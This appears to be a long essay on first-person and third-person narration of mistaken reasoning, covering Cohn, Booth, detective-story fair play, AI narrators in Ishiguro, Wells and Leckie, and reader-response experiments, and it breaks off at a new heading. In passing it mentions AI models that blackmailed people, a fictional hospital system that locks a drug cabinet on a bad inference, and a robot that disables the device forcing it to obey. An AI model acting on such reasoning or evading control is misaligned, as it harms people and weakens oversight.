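A first-person narrator can judge their past reasoning or simply relive it. Dorrit Cohn, in *Transparent Minds* (1978), calls the first kind of self-narration dissonant and the second consonant. Her main example of dissonance is the narrator of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, who understands his younger self far better than he did at the time and comments at length on his earlier illusions. Her example of consonance is the narrator of Knut Hamsun's *Hunger*, who looks back on the delusions he had as a starving writer without explaining or correcting them.

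A consonant style doesn't reveal whether the narrator has learned anything since. A narrator who is unaware of the error must be consonant about it, while a retrospective narrator must become dissonant at some point.

Cohn also describes narrators who present their past thoughts in the past tense, without "I thought". The library system might write, "Complaints were down to 12. Users were content. What else could it mean?" The context shows that the system has since changed its mind, but on their own these lines look like its present opinion. This technique is free indirect narration again, with the narrator's earlier self in Emma's place. It is the usual way for a retrospective narrator to make an old mistake persuasive, and also where a careless reader is most likely to miss that the narrator has rejected the belief.

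### The library story told four ways

An unaware narrator might tell it like this:

> In September we took 900 bookings a week and had 40 complaints. I began to require two days' notice. We now take 200 bookings a week and have only 12 complaints, so I can answer each one personally. A librarian wrote yesterday that the second floor has become very quiet, and I thanked her. Our users are content. I have recommended the rule to the other branches.

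Everything needed to find the error is here, along with a buried figure, a misread remark and a slippery use of "users". Nobody points any of it out. Compare a retrospective narrator:

> Complaints had fallen from 40 a week to 12, so users had to be content. I recommended the rule to the other branches, and one of them asked how many people were still booking rooms. I looked it up and found that bookings had fallen from 900 a week to 200. I had asked what the people who stayed thought of the rule without ever asking about those who left.

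This version makes the bad inference tempting, then has another branch ask the question that defeats it. If the lesson is to doubt one's own reasoning, it might be better for the narrator to ask the question unprompted, perhaps because it notices that the result is suspiciously good.

The third-person inside view can stay closer to the error than either:

> The system compared September's forty complaints a week with November's twelve. So the rule had worked. People liked to plan ahead once someone encouraged them. The second floor was quiet, the rooms were tidy, and there was really no reason for the other branches to wait.

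Here the narrator's grammar supports the system's judgement, and the only evidence against it is the quiet floor and the tidy rooms. Outside correction, in the form of a note by the head librarian, takes the opposite approach:

> The booking system reported that users were content because weekly complaints had fallen from 40 to 12. But weekly bookings had fallen from 900 to 200 over the same period, so complaints had risen from 4.4% of bookings to 6%. Before recommending the rule, the system should have checked how many people were still using the rooms.

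The note is the clearest of the four and the only one that readers cannot misunderstand. It also shows them a method they can reuse, comparing complaints with bookings. But no reader is tempted to think that the users were content, so readers get no practice in resisting that thought.

The librarian's reasoning may be flawed too. If the figures come from one week in September and one in November, the difference between 4.4% and 6% could easily be luck. With only 12 complaints in the second week, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The loss of 700 bookings is much stronger evidence that something went wrong. A character who corrects the narrator can also be overconfident, and readers who have learned to trust that character may be less likely to notice.

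### Moving one number

The unaware narrator above mentions the fall in bookings before claiming that users are content. Readers who compare the numbers are ahead of the system from then on, and they read "Our users are content" with dramatic irony. Suppose that the writer moves the figures to the end and changes little else:

> Complaints have fallen from 40 a week to 12 since I began requiring two days' notice. Our users are content, and I have recommended the rule to the other branches. They needn't worry about the extra work. We used to handle 900 bookings a week, and now we handle 200.

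The narrator understands no more than before, but many readers will have accepted its conclusion by the time they reach the last sentence, and then have to reject it. They now share the narrator's mistake. The order of the facts is enough to produce this effect, so the narrator doesn't need to confess.

The two effects feel different. The writing coach Jason Black remarks, in *Even Smart Characters Make Dumb Mistakes*, that a sudden mistake can make readers gasp, while one they see coming can make them laugh or cringe. With the early figure, readers practise spotting a flaw in somebody else's argument, while with the late one they find out that they had just accepted a flawed argument themselves and that it had felt fine. Because only the late figure makes readers examine their own reasoning, in theory it seems to prepare them better to suspect it.

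A writer can't have both mystery and irony at full strength. Booth makes this point about Frank Churchill's secret engagement in Austen's *Emma*. The longer readers are in doubt about Frank, the less they can enjoy the contrast between Emma's theories and the truth. If they guess the engagement early, they can enjoy all of Emma's misreadings, but they lose the mystery. Booth finds that readers notice ironies on a second reading that they missed on the first, and he thinks Austen may have weakened the irony by trying to keep the secret.

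Terlunen is more sympathetic to the secret and gives first readings more credit. On rereading, a plot twist becomes dramatic irony, and people who know the ending can't return to not knowing it. Each reader can therefore share the mistake only once. Theefffect also depends on what happens after the revelation. When Emma hears of the engagement, she jumps with surprise, then says that she must think about it for at least half a day before she can understand it. Over the following chapters, she reviews old conversations and works out what they really meant. Austen gives her and readers time to find where the reasoning went wrong. The late version of the library story stops at the number 200, so readers who enjoy the surprise and read on may remember only that the system was wrong.

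### Whether readers had a fair chance

If the bookings figure first appeared in the last line, with nothing earlier to suggest it, readers could complain that they had been set up, since they reasoned from the information they had. An error they could not have caught would only remind them that information may be missing, and would give them nothing to do differently next time.

Detective writers call the relevant standard fair play. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) defines it as giving readers a mystery they could in theory solve before the solution arrives, but which is hard enough to be worth solving. The paper models fair play with two imaginary readers. A gullible reader follows the obvious interpretation of each clue, while a brilliant one, modelled on a detective such as Sherlock Holmes, finds the explanation that accounts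 for all of them.

Wagner and colleagues measure a reader's ignorance by how much probability the reader gives to the truth. In the simplest case, ignorance in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. The library story has two hypotheses, that users are content and that they have left, and the second is true. A reader with no opinion gives each 50%, which is one bit of ignorance. A reader whom the narrator has made 90% sure that users are content gives the truth only 10%, which is about 3.3 bits. That reader is worse off than someone who has read nothing, which Wagner and colleagues call strong surprise. A reader who has compared the two bookings figures and is 90% sure that users have left has only about 0.15 bits of ignorance.

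Wagner and colleagues use these definitions to prove that a reader cannot be both intelligent and strongly surprised if the story keeps to the conventions of its genre. On average, clues bring a brilliant reader closer to the truth. An intelligent reader stays close to the brilliant one and so, on average, cannot end up more ignorant than at the start. A story that is both surprising and fair therefore has to work for two different readers, or for one reader who changes. They suggest hindsight as an example, in which someone mentally rereads the story with better understanding. Self-suspicion seems to require a similar rereading, but before the revelation.

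The theorem is about averages over many stories, so in a single story a reader can weigh the evidence properly and still be wrong. Such a story might teach that good reasoning sometimes fails, but it would not show readers how to reason better.

A story can be fair to readers without giving them the decisive number early. In the third-person telling, readers never learn how many bookings there are, but they learn that the second floor is quiet, which gives them a reason to ask how many people still come. In practice, noticing that a number is missing may be more useful than knowing how to use one that is given, because a reasoner often has only its own account to check, as the hospital system did.

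The mistake also has to be one the character would plausibly make. The blog post *idiot plots* describes stories in which supposedly intelligent characters repeatedly overlook the obvious for no plausible reason. It makes an exception for comic characters such as Bertie Wooster, whom nobody expects to be clever. Complications Ensue's *brilliantly dumb decisions* (2020) distinguishes mistakes that characters make because the writers need them to from mistakes that real people make. The Write Conversation (2026) advises writers to "make the lie smarter than the hero."

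By that standard, the library system's mistake needs a better explanation. Readers will wonder why software that can manage 900 bookings a week didn't divide the number of complaints by the number of bookings. The writer could explain that weekly bookings had stayed near 900 for years, so a simple count of complaints had always been a good guide to how people felt. The system then makes its mistake by relying on a habit that worked until its own rule change made it unreliable. This error is much better for teaching, because readers have similar habits.

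Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and about fiction that teaches reasoning, complains in *Rationalist Fiction* (2009) that nobody can learn to reason from Sherlock Holmes, because Holmes finds the right clues as if by magic and explains them afterwards. He prefers A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels, whose hero uses techniques that other people in his world have also learned. Van Vogt explains some of these techniques to readers and puts readers in the hero's position as he uses one. A commenter defended Holmes, arguing that he usually makes two deductions and explains the first, which gives readers a pattern to try on the second before he reveals the answer.

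An unaware narrator fails Yudkowsky's test because it never makes the check that would have exposed its mistake, so readers have to work out the check themselves. The librarian's note describes the check but, like Holmes, only after the event. A retrospective narrator can do more by taking readers through the moment when it first felt certain and the moment when it thought to look at the bookings. It could even follow the commenter's pattern by explaining its mistake about complaints, then claiming a second success, such as a fall in overdue books after the library raised its fines, and leaving readers to ask whether people were still borrowing.

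*Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) announced, on the forum LessWrong, a series of posts that Yudkowsky later wrote about intelligent characters. According to a reply there, the novelist Wildbow looked at the guide and said, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural." A developer who wants thousands of stories from a language model can't rely on instinct. When Wagner and colleagues asked models to write logical detective stories with a misleading suspect, the models managed to mislead but generally didn't supply clues that led to the solution. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The failure is still worth testing for, because a training story with this fault would make a bad argument look sound without giving readers a fair chance to see through it. One test would be to remove the ending from each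 story and ask several readers, human or machine, what the narrator has overlooked. A story would fail if no reader could tell, because it is unfair, or if every reader could tell at once, because the reasoning never looked sound.

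## AI narrators in published novels and stories

Machines now narrate enough novels for critics to write whole books about them. Humann's *A tale told by a machine* (2023) covers recent examples, including Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* and Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*. According to its publisher, the study is mainly about selfhood and whether machines differ much from people. Critics have paid less attention to whether these narrators reason well. *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is the best novel for studying this, because its plot depends on a belief that the narrator reaches sincerely and most readers will at first reject.

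Klara is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that parents buy to keep a teenager company. She comes to believe that the Sun, whom she calls "he", can heal the sick, and she acts on that belief when Josie, the girl she lives with, falls dangerously ill.

### How Klara comes to believe in the Sun

Klara's reasoning starts from a true belief, that sunlight gives her strength. In the novel's opening pages, published on the Booker Prize website as *An extract from Klara and the Sun by Kazuo Ishiguro*, she is waiting in a store for a buyer. Another AF, Rex, tells her that she can get strong by touching a patch of sunlight on the floor. When she touches it, it fades. She immediately thinks this might be chance, but Rex accuses her of greedily taking all the nourishment, and the store has gone dark, so she is "no longer so sure". She eventually persuades herself that he was teasing. Klara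 therefore knows from the start that one event can follow another by coincidence, though a confident speaker can make her doubt it.

Klara doesn't consider coincidence in the case that matters most. From the store window she watches a homeless man, whom she calls Beggar Man, and his dog. One day they lie so still that she thinks they have died. The next morning is sunny, and the man is sitting up and smiling. Klara concludes that "a special kind of nourishment from the Sun had saved them," though the man may just have been asleep. Paul Kincaid, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, points out that readers never learn what happened because they have only Klara's sparse account.

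Klara adds love to her theory in a second scene, when she sees an elderly man and woman embrace in the street, apparently after years apart, while the Sun shines on them. Ungureanu and Maleeva (2025), in *Bioengineering, AI Spirituality, and Environmental Crisis*, argue that she takes the light as a reward for the couple's feelings, and that when Josie is ill, she reasons by analogy from both scenes.

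In an interview for NPT's book programme *A Word on Words*, Ishiguro said that Klara reaches her conclusion "very logically". The Sun feeds her, so she assumes that he feeds the people outside too. In TimesLIVE's *The way we love now* (2021), he called her reasoning a "crazy child's logic", in which someone who knows only a couple of things puts them together and gets a wild result. Both descriptions seem right. Each of Klara's steps is reasonable given how little she has seen, but she generalises from her own solar panels to human bodies, relies on one recovery from a death that nobody confirmed, and never asks whether people who lie in doorways also get up on cloudy mornings.

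Torres-Romero (2025), in *Technical Narrators and the Possibilities of Cognitive Assemblages*, argues more specifically that Klara draws causal conclusions from correlations, as a machine built for problem-solving might, and that she is too easily attracted to a simple solution because she lacks the bodily feelings that guide human decisions. The first claim is convincing, but the second is doubtful because humans, who do have those feelings, have prayed to the sun for thousands of years.

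### A belief that survives every test

Josie's illness is a side effect of "lifting", a genetic procedure that parents choose in order to make their children more intelligent. Lifting has already killed her sister. Klara watches the light in Josie's bedroom for signs of the Sun's special help, but none comes and Josie gets worse. This is evidence against Klara's theory, but she decides that the Sun needs persuading.

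From Josie's window the Sun appears to set at a neighbour's barn, so Klara goes there at sunset to ask for help. She remembers a roadworks machine that blew out so much smoke that it hid the sky for days and left her weak. She calls it the Cootings Machine, presumably after the name on its side. Because the smoke harmed her, she assumes that the Sun must hate the machine too, and she offers to destroy it if he will heal Josie.

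Josie's father, Paul, an engineer, tells Klara that a fluid from her own body would wreck the machine, though losing it could damage her mind. She agrees without hesitation, and they destroy the machine, but then she sees another one. Josie's condition deteriorates, and Klara concludes that she has failed to keep her side of the bargain. She returns to the barn and argues that Josie and her friend Rick deserve an exception because they truly love each other.

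In *Klara and the Sun*, Klara adds a condition every time the Sun fails to help. She first believes that he has to be asked, then that he wants something in return, and finally that he cares about love. Each condition makes sense if her earlier beliefs are true, but none could have shown her that the Sun wasn't listening. Klara has new evidence, while Stevens in *The Remains of the Day* keeps rereading the same letter, but both find what they already believed.

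Rick and Paul could have shown Klara where her reasoning fails, but neither does, and she makes this harder by keeping most of it secret. Rick carries her across the fields to the barn, although, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Klara and the Sun*, he privately regards her plan as "AF superstition". Paul's reasons for helping are less clear. Kincaid's Strange Horizons review suggests that he may see the scheme as his daughter's only remaining hope, or may want to weaken Klara for a reason of his own that emerges later. By the time she reaches the Cootings Machine, she is about to destroy someone else's property and risk her own mind because one beggar seemed to recover in the sunlight. She ought to suspect her own reasoning before doing something this drastic, and telling Paul the whole argument first would have been an easy way to check it.

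### A recovery that settles nothing

One dark morning the Sun breaks through the clouds and floods Josie's bedroom with light, and she begins to get well. Ungureanu and Maleeva ask whether Klara's sacrifice, the love between Josie and Rick, or coincidence caused her recovery, and they leave the question open because Ishiguro does. He lets Klara keep her faith, though he told NPT that whether to shatter it was one of his big questions from the beginning.

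Ishiguro does undermine part of Klara's argument. Josie recovers, prepares for college and drifts away from Rick, so their love doesn't last as Klara promised the Sun it would, at least in the form she expected. Klara worries that the Sun may feel cheated, but she doesn't question whether he had anything to do with Josie's recovery.

Critics disagree about this ending. Kincaid's review calls it "feeble" and "unearned", because everything earlier had pointed towards tragedy and a painful lesson. Ungureanu and Maleeva accept that Klara's beliefs may be an illusion but find them an inspiring model of how people might feel connected to nature again. Torres-Romero takes both sides, arguing that the second machine shows how poorly Klara understands cause and effect, but that her way of bargaining with the Sun, as one party to a relationship of mutual care, also lets readers glimpse truths that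 Western habits of thought tend to miss. Anders, in *Kazuo Ishiguro's Daytime Horror*, compares the novel with films about pagan cults and asks whether Josie is the one being sacrificed.

The most revealing response may be a student newspaper review, The Nassau Weekly's *Nass Recommends Klara and the Sun by Kazuo Ishiguro*. The reviewer at first considered Klara an unreliable narrator because of her "seemingly fundamental misunderstanding of the world". By the end, her opinions "no longer seem so far-fetched", and the reviewer no longer found her unreliable in the same way. But Klara's reasoning does not improve between the beggar scene and the bedroom scene. Only the outcome changes, and a sick child's recovery after an event does not show that the event caused it.

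A novelist exploring faith can reasonably leave the matter there. But if a writer wanted to teach caution about persuasive arguments, the happy ending could suggest to readers that Klara was right to trust hers. The writer could keep that ending and give readers something to compare it with. For example, Klara might hear years later that another lifted child had recovered that same week, in a room where the blinds stayed shut.

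### Klara's other mistakes

Klara is rarely wrong about what is in front of her. LitCharts ranks her among the most literally objective narrators, but notes that she seems oblivious to the ethical problems beneath the surfaces she describes. When a scene is complicated, her vision splits into boxes, and she reports each one. In one passage that Torres-Romero quotes, one box shows the store manager's eyes, full of kindness and sadness, while another shows her mouth, in which Klara detects anger and frustration. Readers therefore see the evidence before Klara interprets it, so they can check her more easily than a narrator who gives only conclusions.

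Klara's mistake about the Sun is mainly misinterpretation, one of the six types of unreliability. She also underevaluates. When Josie's friends mistreat her at a party and Josie lets them, Klara decides that they are probably kind underneath and afraid of being lonely. She may be right about the loneliness, but she judges them far too mildly. Shang (2024), in *Robotic Narrative, Mindreading and Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, attributes this leniency to programmed loyalty, since Klara assumes that anyone close to Josie must be good.

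Klara also underreports her own feelings. Xiao, in *Dissonances of Emotions*, notices that when Josie calls Rick her best friend, someone asks about the odd expression on Klara's face, although Klara's narration has shown little distress. Xiao thinks the missing emotions appear in symbols, such as a bull that Klara sees on a trip with Josie's mother, Chrissie. The bull seems to Klara so full of anger that it belongs deep underground. For Xiao, it reflects negative experiences that Klara's cheerful account leaves out. Torres-Romero interprets it as a repressed wish for Chrissie's love. They agree that Klara is leaving something out, but it is hard to say what because readers have only her account.

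Klara misreads Chrissie more seriously than she misreads anyone else. Before buying Klara, Chrissie asks her to imitate Josie's walk, and on the trip she asks Klara to speak as Josie. Klara takes these requests as a test of how carefully she has been observing, but Chrissie is planning for Josie's death. A scientist, Capaldi, is building a replica of Josie, and Chrissie wants Klara to inhabit it and become her daughter. Paul may have hoped to sabotage this plan. Ishiguro shows readers both imitations and lets Klara explain them innocently, much as a detective writer shows readers a clue but misleads them about what it means.

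It is unclear how many readers accept her explanation. Shang writes that readers can discern Chrissie's intention while Klara has never considered the idea. Kincaid writes that about two-thirds of the way through, "we discover, with a shock" what Chrissie is planning. Shang found dramatic irony in the same scenes where Kincaid shared Klara's mistake. Each critic is probably generalising about readers from one reading.

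Capaldi and Chrissie tell Klara about the plan. Paul then asks her whether she could ever learn Josie's heart, which he compares to a house with rooms inside rooms, and she answers that there is a good chance she could. At the end of the novel, as she sorts through her memories in a scrapyard, she says that she would have failed. She now thinks that what made Josie special was never inside Josie but "inside those who loved her". Paul's objection seems to have helped her see this, even though she had an answer to it at the time. Klara can therefore correct herself, at least about her own abilities, but she never examines her beliefs about the Sun in the same way.

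Klara's new view may also be wrong. Ungureanu and Maleeva object that it places a person's uniqueness entirely in other people, and so devalues the person's own personality and the experiences they have alone. Klara also never got to test it, because Josie survived.

Klara's account is hard to verify even in the novel's last scene. A woman visits Klara in the scrapyard, and Klara identifies her as the manager of the old store. Singler's *Klara and the Sun Belief in Robots* (2021) accepts this and notes that the visitor limps as Josie did. A more suspicious reader may conclude that the visitor is Josie, and that Klara, whose mind is failing, no longer recognises her.

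### Murderbot and Breq

The narrator of Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), which privately calls itself Murderbot, is a security robot made partly of human tissue. A company rents it out to protect a team of scientists. It has secretly disabled the device that forced it to obey, and it mostly uses its freedom to watch television serials. "As a heartless killing machine, I was a terrible failure," it says on the first page. It claims the scientists are a nuisance, but when a huge creature seizes one of them, it climbs into the creature's mouth to get her out, then gently coaxes her terrified colleague to safety.

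Murderbot reports these events accurately but underreports its feelings about them. Readers are seldom misled for long, because they can see through its jokes and its actions contradict them. The scientists also notice that it cares about them. Murderbot gradually becomes more candid, though at the end it leaves the people who have offered it a home because it doesn't want anyone else to decide what it wants. The irony is mostly affectionate, and readers learn from it to compare a narrator's stated motives with its actions. This habit is useful for judging other people, but readers may never apply it to themselves.

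The sequel, *Artificial Condition* (2018), comes closer to showing a narrator that suspects itself. Murderbot knows that it once took part in killing 57 people at a mine, but the company has erased most of the memory, and it fears that it may have chosen to kill them. It travels to the mine to look for records rather than assume that it is innocent or guilty, and learns that sabotage software caused the killings. Murderbot therefore relies on evidence from outside its own memory, whereas Klara never looks for evidence about the Sun that doesn't depend on her own interpretation. Readers begin the book as uncertain as Murderbot is, so they have no false belief to give up.

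Breq, who narrates Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), used to be the mind of a warship and controlled thousands of human bodies, but now has only one. Her native language doesn't mark gender, so she calls everyone "she". When she speaks other languages, she has to guess people's gender and worries about guessing wrong. She admits this in the first chapter, so readers know that her "she" doesn't indicate a character's gender. Despite this warning, many probably still picture women and have to revise the picture when another character says "he".

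Breq misreads more than gender. She rescues Seivarden, a former officer of hers, from the snow without understanding why. She is also slow to recognise the loyalty that Seivarden later develops towards her, and eventually learns of it from Seivarden's conduct. As a ship she could monitor her officers' bodies directly, but with only one body she has to judge from faces and behaviour. Breq is a fallible narrator in the strict sense, since her errors come mostly from lost information, but she knows that she has lost it. She often reports her uncertainty along with her guess, as Klara does about human emotions but almost never about the Sun.

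### How much a few novels can show

None of these narrators reasons its way into harming people, as the blackmailing models did. Klara comes closest, but her plan mainly damages a piece of roadworks equipment and herself. The novels show that a writer can hold readers' interest while making an AI's bad inference sympathetic or letting an AI narrator investigate its own past. None of the critics discussed here measured whether such stories make readers or language models more careful.

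The sample is also small and unrepresentative. These books attracted attention because critics or science fiction readers admired them, and recent scholarship on *Klara and the Sun* is mostly about other topics. Nemati Ziarati, Pirnajmuddin and Abbasi (2026), in *The Sun and the Market*, read the novel in terms of economy. The Cincinnati Review's *What We're Reading* criticizes reviewers for treating Klara as an innovation when speculative writers had for decades used AI characters to ask what is special about human minds. A survey of that older fiction might turn up narrators who fail in different ways.

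It is also unclear how closely these characters resemble real AI systems. Hayles argues in *Subversion of the Human Aura* that conscious robots, if they ever exist, would have bodies profoundly unlike ours, and asks whether fiction will explore such differences or gloss over them. Ishiguro told TimesLIVE that Klara began as something like a teddy bear or a doll in a picture book, and her mistakes about the Sun are those of a small child. Her childlike reasoning may be less of a drawback than it seems, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of reasoning like hers.

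## Experiments on how readers respond to first-person narrators

Researchers can test some of the critics' predictions by rewriting a story so that "I" becomes "he" or "she" and giving each version to different readers. Most of these experiments use sad or lonely characters whose reasoning has no obvious flaws, but one uses a narrator whom readers have good reason to doubt.

### A liar in the first and third person

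That narrator is the starving young writer of Hamsun's *Hunger*, whom Cohn also discussed. In the first chapter he lies to strangers, cheats, fails to pay his rent and follows two women home. For *Difficult Empathy* (2016), Van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues gave the chapter, about 8,000 words in Dutch translation, to 76 Dutch high-school students aged 14 to 18. Just over half read the original first-person version. For the others, the researchers turned it into a third-person inside view by changing "I" to "he" and naming the character Henrik, while keeping all his thoughts.

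The students then rated their empathy for the character, which the researchers divided into sympathy for him and seeing things from his perspective. The researchers had expected the change of narrator to affect empathy, but it made no difference to sympathy and no overall difference to perspective-taking. Students older than about seventeen and a half did take his perspective more in the first-person version. However, judging by the spread of ages, only about eight of the 76 were that old, and answers to the three perspective-taking questions didn't fit together well as a scale, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

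Students who read about Henrik in the third person trusted him significantly more than students who read the same story narrated by Henrik. None of the other factors the researchers recorded, including the students' age, general empathy and reading experience, predicted trust.

Van Lissa and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers of the first-person version see the narrator lie to other people and may suspect that he is lying to them too. Readers of the third-person version learn about Henrik from an outside narrator, whose authority they normally accept, and they may transfer some of their trust in that narrator to Henrik. In *Readers' processing of perceptual perspective and stance*, Dixon and Bortolussi (2019) describe how readers of third-person stories use the physical viewpoint as a mental shortcut for inferring the narrator's attitudes, which could help explain this transfer. If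 the narrator always describes Oslo from where Henrik is standing, readers may assume that the narrator is on Henrik's side.

Another possible explanation is the wording of one trust item, "I feel that I can trust the narrator completely." Henrik, who lies, narrates the original, but the rewritten version has an anonymous narrator who has told no lies. Students who took the item literally would have given the rewritten version higher ratings without trusting Henrik any more.

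If the result is real, "So the rule had worked" in the story of the library booking system would be more convincing from an outside narrator than from the system itself. A writer might then choose the third-person inside view to make readers share the mistake, or "I" to put them on their guard. But the students had watched the man lie, which gave them a specific reason for distrust that a sincere AI narrator doesn't give readers.

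The students also wrote comments about the character. Of the 76, 44 expressed mixed feelings, 28 were negative and four were positive. Many called him strange or unpredictable, and very few said they felt close to him. First-person readers expressed pity more often, but this is weak evidence that hearing from him directly moved them. The researchers knew which version each student had read, and they sorted the comments under 21 headings. With that many comparisons, chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant difference, and pity was the only one they found.

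### Tests taken after the story

*Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition* (2021) reports two experiments on whether a story can affect how readers think afterwards even if it doesn't change their feelings about its character. The final samples had 258 and 262 readers. The researchers used Rose Tremain's "The Closing Door", a story of about 3,000 words in which a widow, Marjorie, sees her ten-year-old daughter off to boarding school. Each person read one of three versions. Tremain's original is in the third person and shows Marjorie's thoughts. The researchers wrote a first-person version and a third-person version that describes her only from outside. In the original and the first-person version, Marjorie thinks that she is "bent down by the gravity of love", while in the outside view she is merely bent, with an air of misery.

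Readers then rated how absorbed they had been and how far they identified with Marjorie, and took several tests unrelated to the story. In one, they identified emotions from photographs of eyes. In another, they watched animated triangles and judged whether one was trying to influence the other's thoughts or feelings. The moral tests were indirect. For example, readers completed fragments such as "_ind", on the theory that someone with kindness in mind is more likely to write "kind" than "mind".

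In the first experiment, none of the nine measures differed significantly between versions. Readers of all three versions averaged 70% on the eyes test. Average identification with Marjorie, on a scale from 8 to 56, was 46.6 for the first-person version, 45.4 for the third-person inside view and 44.9 for the outside view. The only significant difference in the second experiment was that first-person readers did worse on detailed questions about the triangles, scoring 2.5 out of 8 against about 3 for each of the other groups. In the first experiment, they had done slightly better than the others on the same questions. Eighteen comparisons would produce about one significant difference by chance, so this one probably means little.

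Readers' general empathy, measured by a questionnaire, accounted for about 14% of the variation in identification in each experiment, after allowing for other factors, while the version of the story accounted for less than 2%.

The researchers also pooled both samples, 520 people in all, and still found no effect of the version. They conclude that the result cannot be due to too small a sample. That seems too strong, since by the usual conventions a sample of 520 divided among three groups has only about an even chance of detecting a small effect. The experiments make a large effect unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

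A comprehension check in the first experiment found that 18 of 104 people who read the outside view thought Marjorie was narrating it, although the text always called her "she". The researchers excluded them and rewrote that version to make it more distant, for instance by replacing "Marjorie" with "Patience's mother". Nine of 101 readers of the new version still made the mistake. Anyone who compares an AI's own account of an error with an engineer's should therefore ask readers whose account they read.

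Because everyone read some version of the story, these results also don't rule out an effect of the story itself, but other research is discouraging. *Reading about minds* (Eekhof, van Krieken and Willems, 2022) reviews experiments in which people understood others better immediately after reading a piece of literary fiction, then describes three failed attempts to replicate the finding. If reading one good story does little for readers' understanding of other people, it probably doesn't do much more for their understanding of their own mistakes.

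### Differences of a tenth of a point

Researchers have looked harder for effects on the experience of reading itself. In *Taking Perspective*, Hartung, Burke and colleagues (2016) had people read eight short Dutch stories, four in the first person and four in the third, and analysed data from 52 readers. Half the stories were originally written in the first person and half in the third. After each story, readers rated their immersion on a seven-point scale, and first-person stories scored 0.16 points higher on average. Finger sensors recorded slightly more bursts of arousal during third-person stories. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the difference fell just short of significance.

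*When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) then reported a much larger online study in which each person read one of four very short stories. The two studies shared four measures of immersion. The table gives the first-person advantage in points on the seven-point scale.

| Measure | 52 readers, eight stories each | 1,843 readers, one story each |
|---|---|---|
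| Feeling transported into the story | 0.22 (significant) | 0.01 |
| Forming mental images | 0.21 (significant) | −0.02 |
| Attention | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Emotional engagement with the main character | 0.11 | 0.13 (significant) |

The estimates for attention and emotional engagement hardly changed between the studies, although the two effects that were significant in the first disappeared in the second. The simplest interpretation is that first-person narration brings readers a little closer to a character, by about a tenth of a point, and that only the larger study had enough readers to distinguish this from chance. In that study, first-person readers also rated a statement about seeing through the main character's eyes about a quarter of a point higher.

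The smaller study's results suggest a problem with the whole method. Readers rated rewritten stories about a third of a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than stories left as published, whether the rewrite was into first person or third. In the *Hunger* experiment, only the third-person version was rewritten, so the experiment compared Hamsun's published text with an edited one. Clumsy editing would not obviously make readers trust Henrik more, but it could have hidden an effect on sympathy.

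*First- or Third-Person* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a third-person original, Arthur Schnitzler's novella *A Farewell*, about a man who waits for days for his married lover before learning that she is dying. Changing the pronouns was enough to produce a first-person version of almost exactly the same length. The 208 participants read the story or heard a professional performer read it. The choice of "I" or "he" had no significant effect on their empathy, their identification, or their sense of interacting with the man as though he were a real person. Participants who heard the story felt less personal distress than those who read it.

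Writers can signal a point of view with verbs of thinking and descriptions of feeling as well as with pronouns. Eekhof, Van Krieken and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement with narrative characters*, varied such markers in two literary stories and found no effect on how readers engaged with the characters. Engagement varied instead with how good the readers were at understanding other people. Similarly, empathetic readers of Tremain's story identified with Marjorie in every version.

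These studies give little support to the idea that first-person narration has a special effect on readers, so the use of "I" alone is not a good reason to prefer an AI's own account to a third-person account of its thoughts.

### Reasons that make a character look worse

Showing a character's thoughts may matter more than the choice of pronoun, but it doesn't always create the sympathy that Booth found in *Emma*. In *Reader reactions to psychological perspective*, Dixon, Saadat and Bortolussi (2021) separated two responses that discussions of sympathy tend to combine: how reasonable and rational a character seems, and how much readers identify with the character and feel similar to them. Access to a character's thoughts made readers judge the character as less reasonable, and first-person narration made them identify with the character less.

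Dixon and colleagues suggest that readers who cannot see a character's thoughts have to supply their own. Readers presumably supply reasons they would find acceptable, and the reasons given in the text may be worse. In the hospital story, a reader who knew only that the system had locked the drug cabinet might assume it had detected a real theft. Readers cannot assume this once they see the system's reasoning: "She came only at night, so she must have been hiding something."

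This helps a writer who wants readers to notice bad reasoning, since showing the reasoning may be enough to make some of them doubt it. But it may make shared mistake harder to achieve, because readers have to find the reasoning convincing. A writer could avoid the problem by giving only the premises and letting readers draw the conclusion themselves, which would make the readers at least partly responsible for the error.

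The finding about identification conflicts with the small first-person advantage in the large Dutch study and with the null results for Schnitzler, but the studies used different measures and stories. Booth could also reply that he was writing about a whole novel by Jane Austen, in which readers have hundreds of pages to develop sympathy for Emma.

### Plausible claims from unreliable people

Readers of an unreliable narrator have to decide which statements to believe. In *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016) studied this partly by timing how long people took to read a sentence, since people slow down when a sentence contradicts what they already believe about a story. In one of their short stories, Rodney, a man at a party, says there are wolves in the backyard. Some readers are told that he is sober, others that he has taken a hallucinogenic drug.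 Later his friend looks outside and sees either wolves or people they know.

Readers were slower when the later sentence contradicted a credible speaker or proved right a speaker who wasn't credible. So they had taken the second speaker's condition into account and disbelieved him. A second experiment used ordinary, plausible claims. Readers then slowed down at the contradiction whether or not the speaker was credible, which suggests that they had accepted the plausible claim even from someone they had good reason to distrust.

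The third experiment used modified versions of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart", whose narrator insists that he is sane while explaining how he murdered an old man. Readers rated him insane, but they were more likely to believe his account of a particular event when it was plausible and other characters confirmed it.

This is usually a sensible way to read, because a mad narrator can still be right about when the police arrived. But it means labelling a narrator unreliable won't protect readers from a bad inference that sounds ordinary. "Complaints are down, so users are content" is one such inference, and readers could mistake the librarian's remark about the quiet second floor for confirmation. A warning at the start of the story might lead them to look for strange claims and miss this ordinary one.

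### Audiences who agree with the speaker

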